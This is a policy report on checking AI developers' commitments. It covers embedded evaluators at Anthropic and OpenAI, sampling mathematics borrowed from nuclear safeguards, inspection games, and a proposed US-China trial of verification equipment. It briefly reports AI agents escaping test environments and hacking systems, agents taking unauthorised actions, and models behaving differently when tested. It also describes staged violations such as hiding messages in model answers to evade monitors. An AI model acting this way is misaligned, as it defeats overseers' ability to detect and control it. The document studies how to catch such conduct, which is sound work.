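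In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to pace their development and described embedded evaluators as "the key step for verifiability" of any commitment to do so (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Amodei cited banking as a precedent, where regulators sometimes station supervisors among a bank's employees.

### From testing models to examining developers

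Until recently, evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, still worked this way in September 2026, when it had ten business days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 over an online connection. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version (METR, 2026).

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why external tests miss serious risks. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model in use. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

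People had made these arguments for years, but the companies made their promises only after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) recounts. Apollo says that tests of the final model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. In Iraq in 1991, too, inspectors gained wider access only after a public failure.

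### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team on 15 October. The six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. However, it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

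OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. The agreements the company announced on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower, and each of the four organisations has its own task:

- Apollo Research, a safety lab, asks whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would detect it.
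- METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reviews the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, helps OpenAI monitor and debug training.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work because Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe each organization's terms in some detail.

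| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing. Eleven weeks for the first report | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Most internal tools and systems | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove any non-public information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
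| What evaluators can say about redactions | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | No use of staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

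Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, although Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refuses. The pilot covers at least one internal-only model, but the public will learn nothing about that model, even though risks inside the company were a main reason for placing evaluators there.

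Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Evaluators might find problems in those messages that nobody thought to mention in an interview. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

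The rules on conversations are a weakness for verification. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. This would probably deter employees who want to report wrongdoing in confidence. OpenAI can also decline to confirm what an employee said. Apollo can then tell readers that OpenAI declined, which is useful, but it can't publish the information without other evidence.

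*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. An AI agreement would need a firm limit on this delay, since a party could use the time to remove evidence of a violation.

Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee also receives the unredacted report, so someone outside the company's management will see all the evidence. But the committee is part of OpenAI's structure, whereas the commissions that handled disputes under the missile treaties had members from both sides.

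### What METR found at Anthropic

Most published findings concern Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The reports work somewhat like declarations, and METR has checked several. In a pilot review, METR (2025) saw redacted and unredacted drafts and received more evidence when it asked. As a result, both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions.

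Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found that the report's evidence did not adequately support this claim. The report relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests and other later evidence supported it. It expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published both its original review and an updated one with an account of the differences.

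The public version of the August report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of only the public version could not have seen how close to 2 the company's own estimate was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

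METR then made its own estimate. Its staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, which over eleven weeks amounts to roughly half a year of one person's work. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free.

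METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. Its main estimate, based on an index of model capabilities, was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

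When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The first calculation may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests also depended on a disputed correction. If an agreement had forbidden Anthropic to more than double its earlier pace, METR could not have said whether Anthropic was complying, even after eleven weeks with the company's cooperation.

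Readers can't examine most of the reasoning either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

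Earlier redactions had mattered much less. In March, METR (2026) examined five redactions in another Anthropic report and judged that publishing the passages would have harmed the company somewhat without helping the public much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Deeper access seems to have led to heavier redaction, which makes sense because evaluators who see more confidential information base more of their conclusions on things they can't publish.

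Evaluators have gained some publication rights in return. Anthropic could edit METR's words in the September summary of Claude Opus 5.5, but for the November assessment it could only remove non-public information, and METR could tell readers when information had been removed. The OpenAI agreements that followed have similar provisions. Transluce will document its working conditions under a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so that readers can compare them with those of other evaluations. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

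### Practice with a willing host

Outside evaluations give both sides realistic practice in handling confidentiality. Anthropic could lose a great deal if competitors learned its methods, so its objections to sharing them are as real as the Soviet objections to the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk. Evaluators are also learning which records to ask for, and companies are learning how much they can show. Future inspectors could reuse the rules on redaction, staff interviews and disputes, or at least avoid repeating the mistakes in them.

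Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too small and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) shares part of the concern, warning that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

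The criticism of METR's authority is correct, but METR did publish findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed. For an international agreement, the larger problem is that METR found errors by comparing documents that Anthropic had chosen to hand over. If Anthropic had kept a second set of records or trained a model on undisclosed chips, nothing in these reviews shows that METR would have noticed. Embedded evaluators are practising how to check declared work but learning very little about how to find undeclared work.

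Companies could narrow this gap by planting a false record and seeing whether the evaluators find it. METR, an outside evaluator, has already tested companies in a similar way. It lists exercises in which it red-teamed the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents.

The exercise is also easier because no rivals are involved. Anthropic removed evidence to keep it from other developers, but under an international agreement a rival government would want to see that evidence. It would have to accept the verdict of a neutral inspectorate, much as governments rely on the IAEA, or send its own inspectors. The present arrangements are much better practice for a neutral inspectorate, because a host would surely insist on much stricter managed access for a rival's inspectors.

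### Audits that companies cannot refuse

More companies will soon work with outside evaluators. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before the standards they should check against are settled. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord.

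An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of advanced AI to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could correct their methods from one year to the next, and a company could not end the audits after an unwelcome report.

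The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). METR gives technical assistance to the Commission's AI Office, so some of what it learns when companies invite it in may reach officials who can evaluate models without an invitation.

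Those officials may soon have to work inside a company that is less willing to host them. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers already argue that the law's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority.

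## What a passed test shows about catching a cheat

No verifier can check everything a large AI developer does. METR's evaluators studied only some of Anthropic's records, and recomputation repeats only a sample of the declared work. The verifier therefore has to decide how many checks are enough. It also has to judge how well a successful trial predicts that it would catch a real cheat, who may not behave like the people who staged the trial.

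### How many records to check

Suppose a developer hands over *N* records, *d* of which are false, and the verifier picks *n* of them at random to check. The sample leaves out any one false record with a probability of 1 − *n*/*N*, so the chance *β* of missing all of them is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Solving for *n* gives the number of checks the verifier needs:

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*d*))

If 20 of 1,000 records are false and the verifier accepts a 10 percent chance of missing them all, it needs about 109 checks (1,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/20))). If only one record is false, it needs 900 checks.

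IAEA (1982) gives this formula in a statistics manual for nuclear safeguards. The number of checks it gives is slightly too high, because a verifier who never picks the same record twice is a little more likely to catch a cheat than the formula implies. In the example, 108 checks would be enough. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* found that the agency's number is at most three too high in all cases relevant to safeguards.

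### The targets behind nuclear inspections

To use the formula, inspectors must first decide how large a violation they need to catch. The IAEA starts from the significant quantity, roughly the material for one bomb. In one of the manual's examples, a store holds 360 containers with an average of 0.375 kilograms of plutonium each, so a state would have to empty about 21 of them to get the significant quantity of 8 kilograms. Inspectors who want a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the emptied containers have to test 48.

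Inspectors also have to find the loss before the state can use the material. The IAEA estimates how long a prepared state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. Geist (2017), in *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the detection probabilities that inspectors aim for:

| Material | Amount to detect | Detection probability | Time to make weapon parts |
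|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 90% | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other unused forms, 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 90% | The same |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 50% | 3–12 months |

At a power station with 100 fuel assemblies, a state would have to replace 15 with dummies to get 75 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors who test five assemblies have roughly an even chance of finding a dummy. A 50 percent target is less careless than it sounds, because the state would still have to enrich the uranium further, which gives the agency more time and more opportunities to notice.

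A state could also take a little from many containers, which a quick test wouldn't notice. In another of the manual's examples, a plant has 12,000 containers of 20 kilograms each, and inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kilograms. If a state emptied 75 containers, inspectors would need 470 quick tests to find one of them. If it took only a fifth of each container, it would have to tamper with 375, so 96 measurements with a more precise method would give the same chance of detection.

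Spreading the theft over several stores doesn't help the state either, as long as inspectors check each store as thoroughly as if the whole theft had happened there. If the state takes a share *s* of the total from one store, the chance of missing that part is *β*^*s*. The shares add up to 1, so the chance of missing every part is still *β*. An AI verifier could get the same protection against a violation spread over several data centres.

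An AI agreement would need its own amounts and deadlines. Suppose the parties decide that 10²⁵ undeclared operations would be a significant violation. A hidden group of 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach that total in 29 days, so a verifier who inspected every three months could discover the violation two months late.

### Why recomputation can stay cheap

If a fixed share *s* of a very large number of records is false, the formula simplifies to

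*n* ≈ ln(1/*β*)/*s*

where ln is the natural logarithm. The total number of records has dropped out. Suppose a data centre produces ten billion answers a day and 0.1 percent of them are false. The verifier needs to recompute only about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. It would need about the same 3,000 if there were only ten million answers.

The saving from sampling shrinks when a cheat needs only a few false records. If a prover could hide 100 bits in each answer, it could send out a 240,000-bit description of a new training method in 2,400 answers. A random sample of 3,000 answers from ten billion would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of including any of them. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 12.5 million checks. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a large training run than a short leak.

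The calculation also depends on the verifier ensuring that the prover doesn't know which records will be chosen, which is why the prover has to commit to the hashes first. The verifier must also ensure that its check detects false records, and only a trial can show how often it does.

### Thirty catches out of thirty

If a red team stages 30 violations and the verifier catches every one, the organisers can say with 95 percent confidence only that the miss rate is below about 10 percent. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of 30 catches in a row is (1 − *m*)^30, which falls to 5 percent when *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 0.095. If the verifier misses one of the 30, the limit rises to about 15 percent.

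| Staged violations, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Engineers with a few servers can stage thousands of violations, but nobody can afford 300 field inspections. Even if inspectors had found a hidden chemical weapon in all six of Britain's practice challenge inspections, their true miss rate could still have been as high as 39 percent.

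After every repair, the engineers also have to start counting catches and misses again. If a red team gets past the equipment on its twentieth attempt and the engineers fix the flaw, the first 19 catches are evidence about the old design. Repeating the successful attack shows that the repair works against that attack, but the engineers need new attacks to estimate the repaired equipment's miss rate.

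### Cheats who look for the gap

The 10 percent limit holds only if a real violation resembles a random pick from the staged ones. Suppose the 30 trials consisted of ten kinds of violation with three attempts at each. The limit would apply to a cheat who chose a kind at random, but a cheat who knew which kind worked best would use that one, and catching all three staged attempts of that kind can't rule out a miss rate of 63 percent for it. Trials also set no limit on the miss rate for an attack that the red team never thought of, however many are run.

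Cheats also learn. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) reports that habitual fare dodgers on Munich's public transport often recognise the inspectors before they can check anyone. A government could learn much more systematically. It could read the published trial results, build a copy of the monitoring equipment and practise in private until an attack worked. It might try a hundred attacks this way before the verifier faced one.

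Organisers have reason to delay publishing a flaw until engineers have repaired it, but keeping results secret permanently would prevent outside experts from helping to fix flaws. They can publish the results and still hold back some test cases for later trials.

If a method misses 10 percent of violations at random, three independent checks will all miss the same violation only 0.1 percent of the time. But if the cheat has found something the method can't detect, all three will miss it, and adding more checks won't help. American seismologists had the same problem when they averaged many readings of Soviet nuclear tests. Every reading contained the same error, so averaging couldn't remove it.

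### Ten false alarms a day

A verifier that checks one million records a day and wrongly flags one honest record in 100,000 will get ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If the prover cheats and sets off one more alarm that year, investigators have to find it among 3,651. By then they will probably expect every alarm to have an innocent explanation.

Repeating each failed check might solve the problem. If the errors are random, as when a cosmic ray flips a bit, the chance of two in a row is one in ten billion, and the verifier would get a false alarm about once in 27 years. If a difference in software causes the errors, the second check will fail too. The organisers of a trial can find out which kind of error they have by running the equipment on work they know to be honest. They would need about 300,000 checks without an alarm to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below one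 in 100,000. Computers can run that many checks quickly.

According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an IAEA advisory group named the probability of a false alarm as one of four quantities that safeguards had to define. The other three were the significant quantity, the time for detection and the risk of detection.

The parties need this number before an agreement depends on it. Once the agreement is in force, any alarm could lead to an accusation, and a suspected government will want to believe that the equipment often makes mistakes, while its accuser will want to believe the opposite.

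### Whether cheating is worth the risk

How low the miss rate has to be depends on what a cheat could gain. Game theorists study this with inspection games, mathematical models in which an inspector and an inspected party each choose the best response to the other. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to arms control research in the 1960s.

Ticket inspection is a simple case. If a ticket costs 3 euros and the fine is 60, a passenger who cares only about money has no reason to travel without a ticket once inspectors check at least one passenger in 20.

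For arms control, Avenhaus gives a state a gain *G* if it cheats undetected and a penalty *S* if the inspectors catch it. Complying brings neither. Cheating doesn't pay if *βG* is less than (1 − *β*)*S*, which means that the detection probability must satisfy

1 − *β* > *G*/(*G* + *S*)

Inspectors need a more than 50 percent chance of catching a cheat if the gain from cheating equals the penalty. They need more than 10 percent if the penalty is nine times the gain, and more than 90 percent if the gain is nine times the penalty.

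False alarms raise the required detection probability because they also punish honest states. If an honest state loses *F* with probability *a*, the right-hand side becomes (*G* + *aF*)/(*G* + *S*). With a gain of 1, a penalty of 9, a false-alarm loss of 5 and a 20 percent chance of a false alarm, the required probability doubles from 10 to 20 percent.

Avenhaus also shows why inspections should not be optional. If every state complied, inspections would produce only false alarms, so an inspector who could skip them would, and states would then start to cheat. In the model, the state complies if the inspector always inspects and publicly commits to a suitable alarm threshold. Challenge inspections for chemical weapons are optional, and they have likewise gone unused.

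Cryptographers have developed a similar idea. They used to assume either that everyone in a joint computation follows the rules but tries to learn more than they should, or that a cheat will do anything. Protection against a cheat who will do anything is often too slow to use. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) describes a covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. Its protocols catch any attempt to cheat with at least a known probability *ε*, called the deterrence factor.

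In one protocol, one party prepares several encrypted copies of a computation. The other opens all but one to check them and uses the last. Three copies give an *ε* of about 1/2 and ten give about 9/10, so the parties can decide how many copies to prepare based on how much protection they want. Choosing one of ten warhead detectors at random works the same way.

Aumann and Lindell stress that a cheat may still succeed. They also require that a protocol flag only parties that cheated. Sensors in a data centre can't meet that requirement, so the false-alarm correction still matters.

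In the strongest version of their model, a cheat gains nothing if caught. They compare weaker versions to letting a bank robber keep the money after an arrest. This is a serious problem for AI, because a state that has finished training a forbidden model may keep it after inspectors find out. The state then gains from cheating whether or not it is caught, so the detection probability has to exceed *G*/*S* to deter it. If the gain is half the penalty, the required probability rises from one third to one half. If the gain equals the penalty, even certain detection won't deter the state.

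Better evidence can make the penalty larger. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the model so that whoever catches a cheat also receives an unforgeable certificate that convinces outsiders. It argues that even a small chance of detection would then be enough to deter cheating. Signed hashes could do something similar for an AI agreement by letting other governments confirm that a prover had altered its records.

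### When one miss is too many

Imperfect detection is enough to deter cheating when the penalty is large compared with the gain and arrives in time. It may then take few trials to show that a method detects enough violations. If the gain and penalty are equal, the method must detect more than half of violations, and five staged violations, all caught, are enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence that it does. If the gain is 99 times the penalty, the method must detect more than 99 percent, and showing this with the same confidence takes 299 staged violations, all caught.

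Trials can't measure the gain from cheating or the penalty for being caught, though, and a veto in the UN Security Council can make the penalty very small. Deterrence also depends on what the cheat believes. A government that has privately found a way past the equipment thinks its risk of being caught is close to zero, however high the detection rate was in trials.

This calculation no longer holds when one undetected violation could do permanent damage. A thief needs to copy a model's weights only once, and a state that expects a secret model to give it a decisive military advantage may doubt that anyone could punish it. The miss rate then has to be very low whatever the penalty. Three independent methods that each miss 10 percent of violations would together miss 0.1 percent. But if there is a 2 percent chance that a cheat has one trick that defeats all three, the combined miss rate is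 about 2.1 percent, and improving the individual methods would hardly reduce it. A red team should therefore spend much of its time looking for attacks that defeat several methods at once.

Making violations slower also helps, for example by restricting the connections between groups of chips. Suppose the verifier has a 50% chance of noticing a hidden training run each week, independently of the other weeks. It would miss half of all one-week runs. If the restrictions stretched those runs to twelve weeks, it would miss only about one in 4,000.

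## Joint trials and revision rules for an AI agreement

The Chinese government can learn little from a trial that American engineers run on their own equipment, because it can't know how hard the American red team tried. The US government would have the same problem with Chinese trials. Under an AI agreement, both governments would have to believe the figures for missed detections and false alarms, and the simplest way to produce figures they both believe is to run the trials together. The agreement would also need rules for changing its verification methods when the two countries find a fault in a trial, and for changing its limits as AI improves.

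### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, their leaders agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists a new round of AI talks among the most important results of the summit that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held in Beijing in May 2026. These talks began as part of the trade negotiations. In September, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under that arrangement (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

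During Xi's state visit to Washington the same month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Lonergan does not count them as arms control because neither includes verification or enforcement.

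Much about the incident channel is still undecided. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists what the governments have to settle: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report.

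A case from August 2026 shows how hard the first of these is. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) recounts how Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions during controlled tests. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the tests caused no known harm. A strict rule would have required Washington to warn Beijing about all 19 actions, while a loose one would not have required any warnings.

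The Chinese commentary also sees a use for reporting beyond emergencies, because nobody can learn how the risks develop without a record of reported cases. An incident channel could therefore supply some of the feedback that a future verification system needs, even though it verifies nothing itself.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

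That promise would be very hard to check. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds leaves much the same record as one who considers it for an hour, and no military will let a rival watch its officers decide. An agreement about what runs in a civilian data centre is a more promising place to start.

In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a 24 November commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) still described the November dialogue as upcoming and wanted the governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures and wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical capacity together. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

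### What rivals can safely share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines which kinds of safety research the United States and China could share without much danger. Several of its historical examples involve sharing sensitive technology.

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. The United States benefited from safer Soviet weapons, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons they protected.

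The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight to confirm that it carried only the agreed sensors, or could supply its own aircraft instead. The United States and Russia have since left the treaty, but its procedure would suit AI monitoring well. The monitored party could take apart every network tap before anyone installed it, or provide the servers that run the other side's software.

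Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in working with a rival on AI safety:

- The research may make AI more capable as a side effect. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, made them more useful as well as better behaved.
- It may help the rival catch up.
- It may expose secrets.
- It may give one side a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in equipment that both will use.

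They conclude that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation. The first two risks are small for verification, since a device that fingerprints network traffic doesn't make a model more capable. The last two are larger because the equipment has to sit inside the prover's data centre.

They are more wary of shared tests for whether a model can help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because such tests contain sensitive information. But the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) suggests that limited sharing of ways to test for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering novel pathogens, could be among the most valuable results of the talks. Governments could reasonably do both, but a joint trial of monitoring equipment is the safer first project. A good test of a network tap is useful mainly to people who build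 or attack network taps, whereas anyone who reads a good test for pathogen design learns something about pathogens.

Plenty of people could do the work. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, even though their governments have cooperated very little on AI.

### The Safe AI Forum paper

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to examine what the United States and China could verify and the limits of that verification. Its twelve authors are Chinese, American and European, and the Safe AI Forum published it on 24 November.

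The paper starts from the premise that governments have to turn their goals into concrete claims that someone can check. One such claim is "These 5,000 chips ran only models on the approved list in June," because an inspector could find a record that contradicts it. "Our models are safe" is not concrete enough to check in this way.

Shih and colleagues then discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Oversight presumably relies on people with access, like the evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Proof would cover methods such as recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs, which test a claim about a particular computation. Infrastructure would cover the chips, cables and power supply. Each can support a different part of a claim. For example, a proof can confirm that the approved model produced an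 answer, but people still have to decide which models to approve and make sure that the chips did no other work.

The paper also considers how the two countries could do verification research that both trust. A government will suspect equipment that its rival designed, however well the equipment performs. Joint research lets each side's engineers see why the other chose a component and raise objections before the design is fixed. By contrast, the Soviet Union raised its objections to the American X-ray scanner when the machine was already at the factory gate.

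Shih and colleagues say the verification mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing, and work with public authorities and industry. They do not speak for their governments, but Chinese and American specialists have written a common account of the problem, which is more than the official dialogue has published.

### A possible first trial

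These proposals don't specify the details of a trial, but one based on equipment that engineers are already building could be small enough to run soon.

The site could be a university laboratory in a third country, such as Switzerland, which hosted the 2024 dialogue. It would need three servers with eight AI chips each. One server would do the declared work, and each country's team would use one of the other two to recompute samples of it. The chips should probably be Nvidia H200s or older. Bessent said in November that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. The Commerce Department had just tightened its rules on Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres, so the organisers would have to clear even this small project with American officials first.

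The prover would make one claim, that during the trial the working server only answered questions with a named model that anyone can download. Network taps would record hashes of the traffic, and the verifier would challenge the prover to produce a random sample of the data that was hashed.

The organisers divide 25 days into 600 one-hour periods. A computer at the host university picks 300 of them for staged violations, 100 of each of these kinds:

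- The prover replaces the declared model with a cheaper or altered version.
- The prover uses some of the chips to train another model.
- The prover hides a message in the wording of the model's answers.

The university gives the schedule to the prover's team and publishes a hash of it, so that nobody can change it later without detection. The verifier's team must label every hour "honest" or "violation". Because half of the hours are honest, a team that labels every hour "violation" will raise 300 false alarms. At the end, the university publishes the schedule, and the two countries swap roles and repeat the trial.

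If the verifier catches all 100 violations of one kind, its miss rate for that kind is below about 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If it raises no false alarm in 300 hours of honest work, its false-alarm rate is below about 1 percent per hour. That limit would still be useless for a large data centre, because a rate of 1 percent an hour for each of 12,500 servers would mean 3,000 false alarms a day. The organisers should leave the equipment running on honest work for another year, which costs little. A year without a false alarm would lower the limit to about 0.03 percent per hour, or roughly 100 false alarms a day at the large site. Engineers could then work on separating alarms caused by hardware faults from the rest.

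Before they start, both teams should agree to publish the catches, misses and false alarms for each kind of violation, along with every dispute over access and how long it took to settle. After the joint measurements of 1988, the American government withheld the official yields, so outside scientists lacked the best data. If an attack succeeds, the teams should report that at once, but they could keep its details private for 90 days while they repair the flaw.

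This trial would provide no evidence about hidden data centres. It would also test only 24 chips, so studying problems of scale would require a larger trial. But the 24-chip trial would give the two governments their first shared figure for how often a method fails.

### Secrets, evasion and delay

A government might refuse to take part for fear of losing secrets. The trial uses a public model and invented questions, so it would put few commercial secrets at risk. Later trials on real work would need more protection. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, suggests using privacy-preserving cryptography, such as zero-knowledge proofs, but these techniques are still too slow to cover everything a large model does.

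The secrets at risk in a small trial are the attackers' own methods. A state that knows an unusual way to break into a server will not use it on a test rack in front of its rival's engineers. The published miss rate would therefore apply only to attacks the teams were willing to reveal, and the true rate against a determined state could be much higher. This is a serious limitation, but it applies to any test that a government's best attackers avoid, including a national one.

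The equipment could also carry something hidden. The organisers can deal with this by keeping the trial hardware at the university permanently and building new units from the public design for any real data centre. Each side would pick some of the new units at random to dismantle, as inspectors would with warhead detectors.

After 25 days of attacking the equipment, the prover's engineers would know it well, and others worry that this would teach them how to cheat. But if the design is public, they could build a copy and learn the same things in secret. In a joint trial, the verifier also sees the attack and can repair the flaw. The prover's team may still find a flaw and not report it, and no rule can prevent that. The verifier should also keep some things secret, such as how its analysts weigh odd readings that don't trigger an alarm.

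The most important objection to joint trials is that they can delay an agreement. A government that doesn't want an agreement can always ask for one more test, and American officials in the 1980s favoured a measuring method partly because it would not help to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Center for American Progress argues that time is the scarcest resource in efforts to control AI. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in China, also urges both governments to move quickly.

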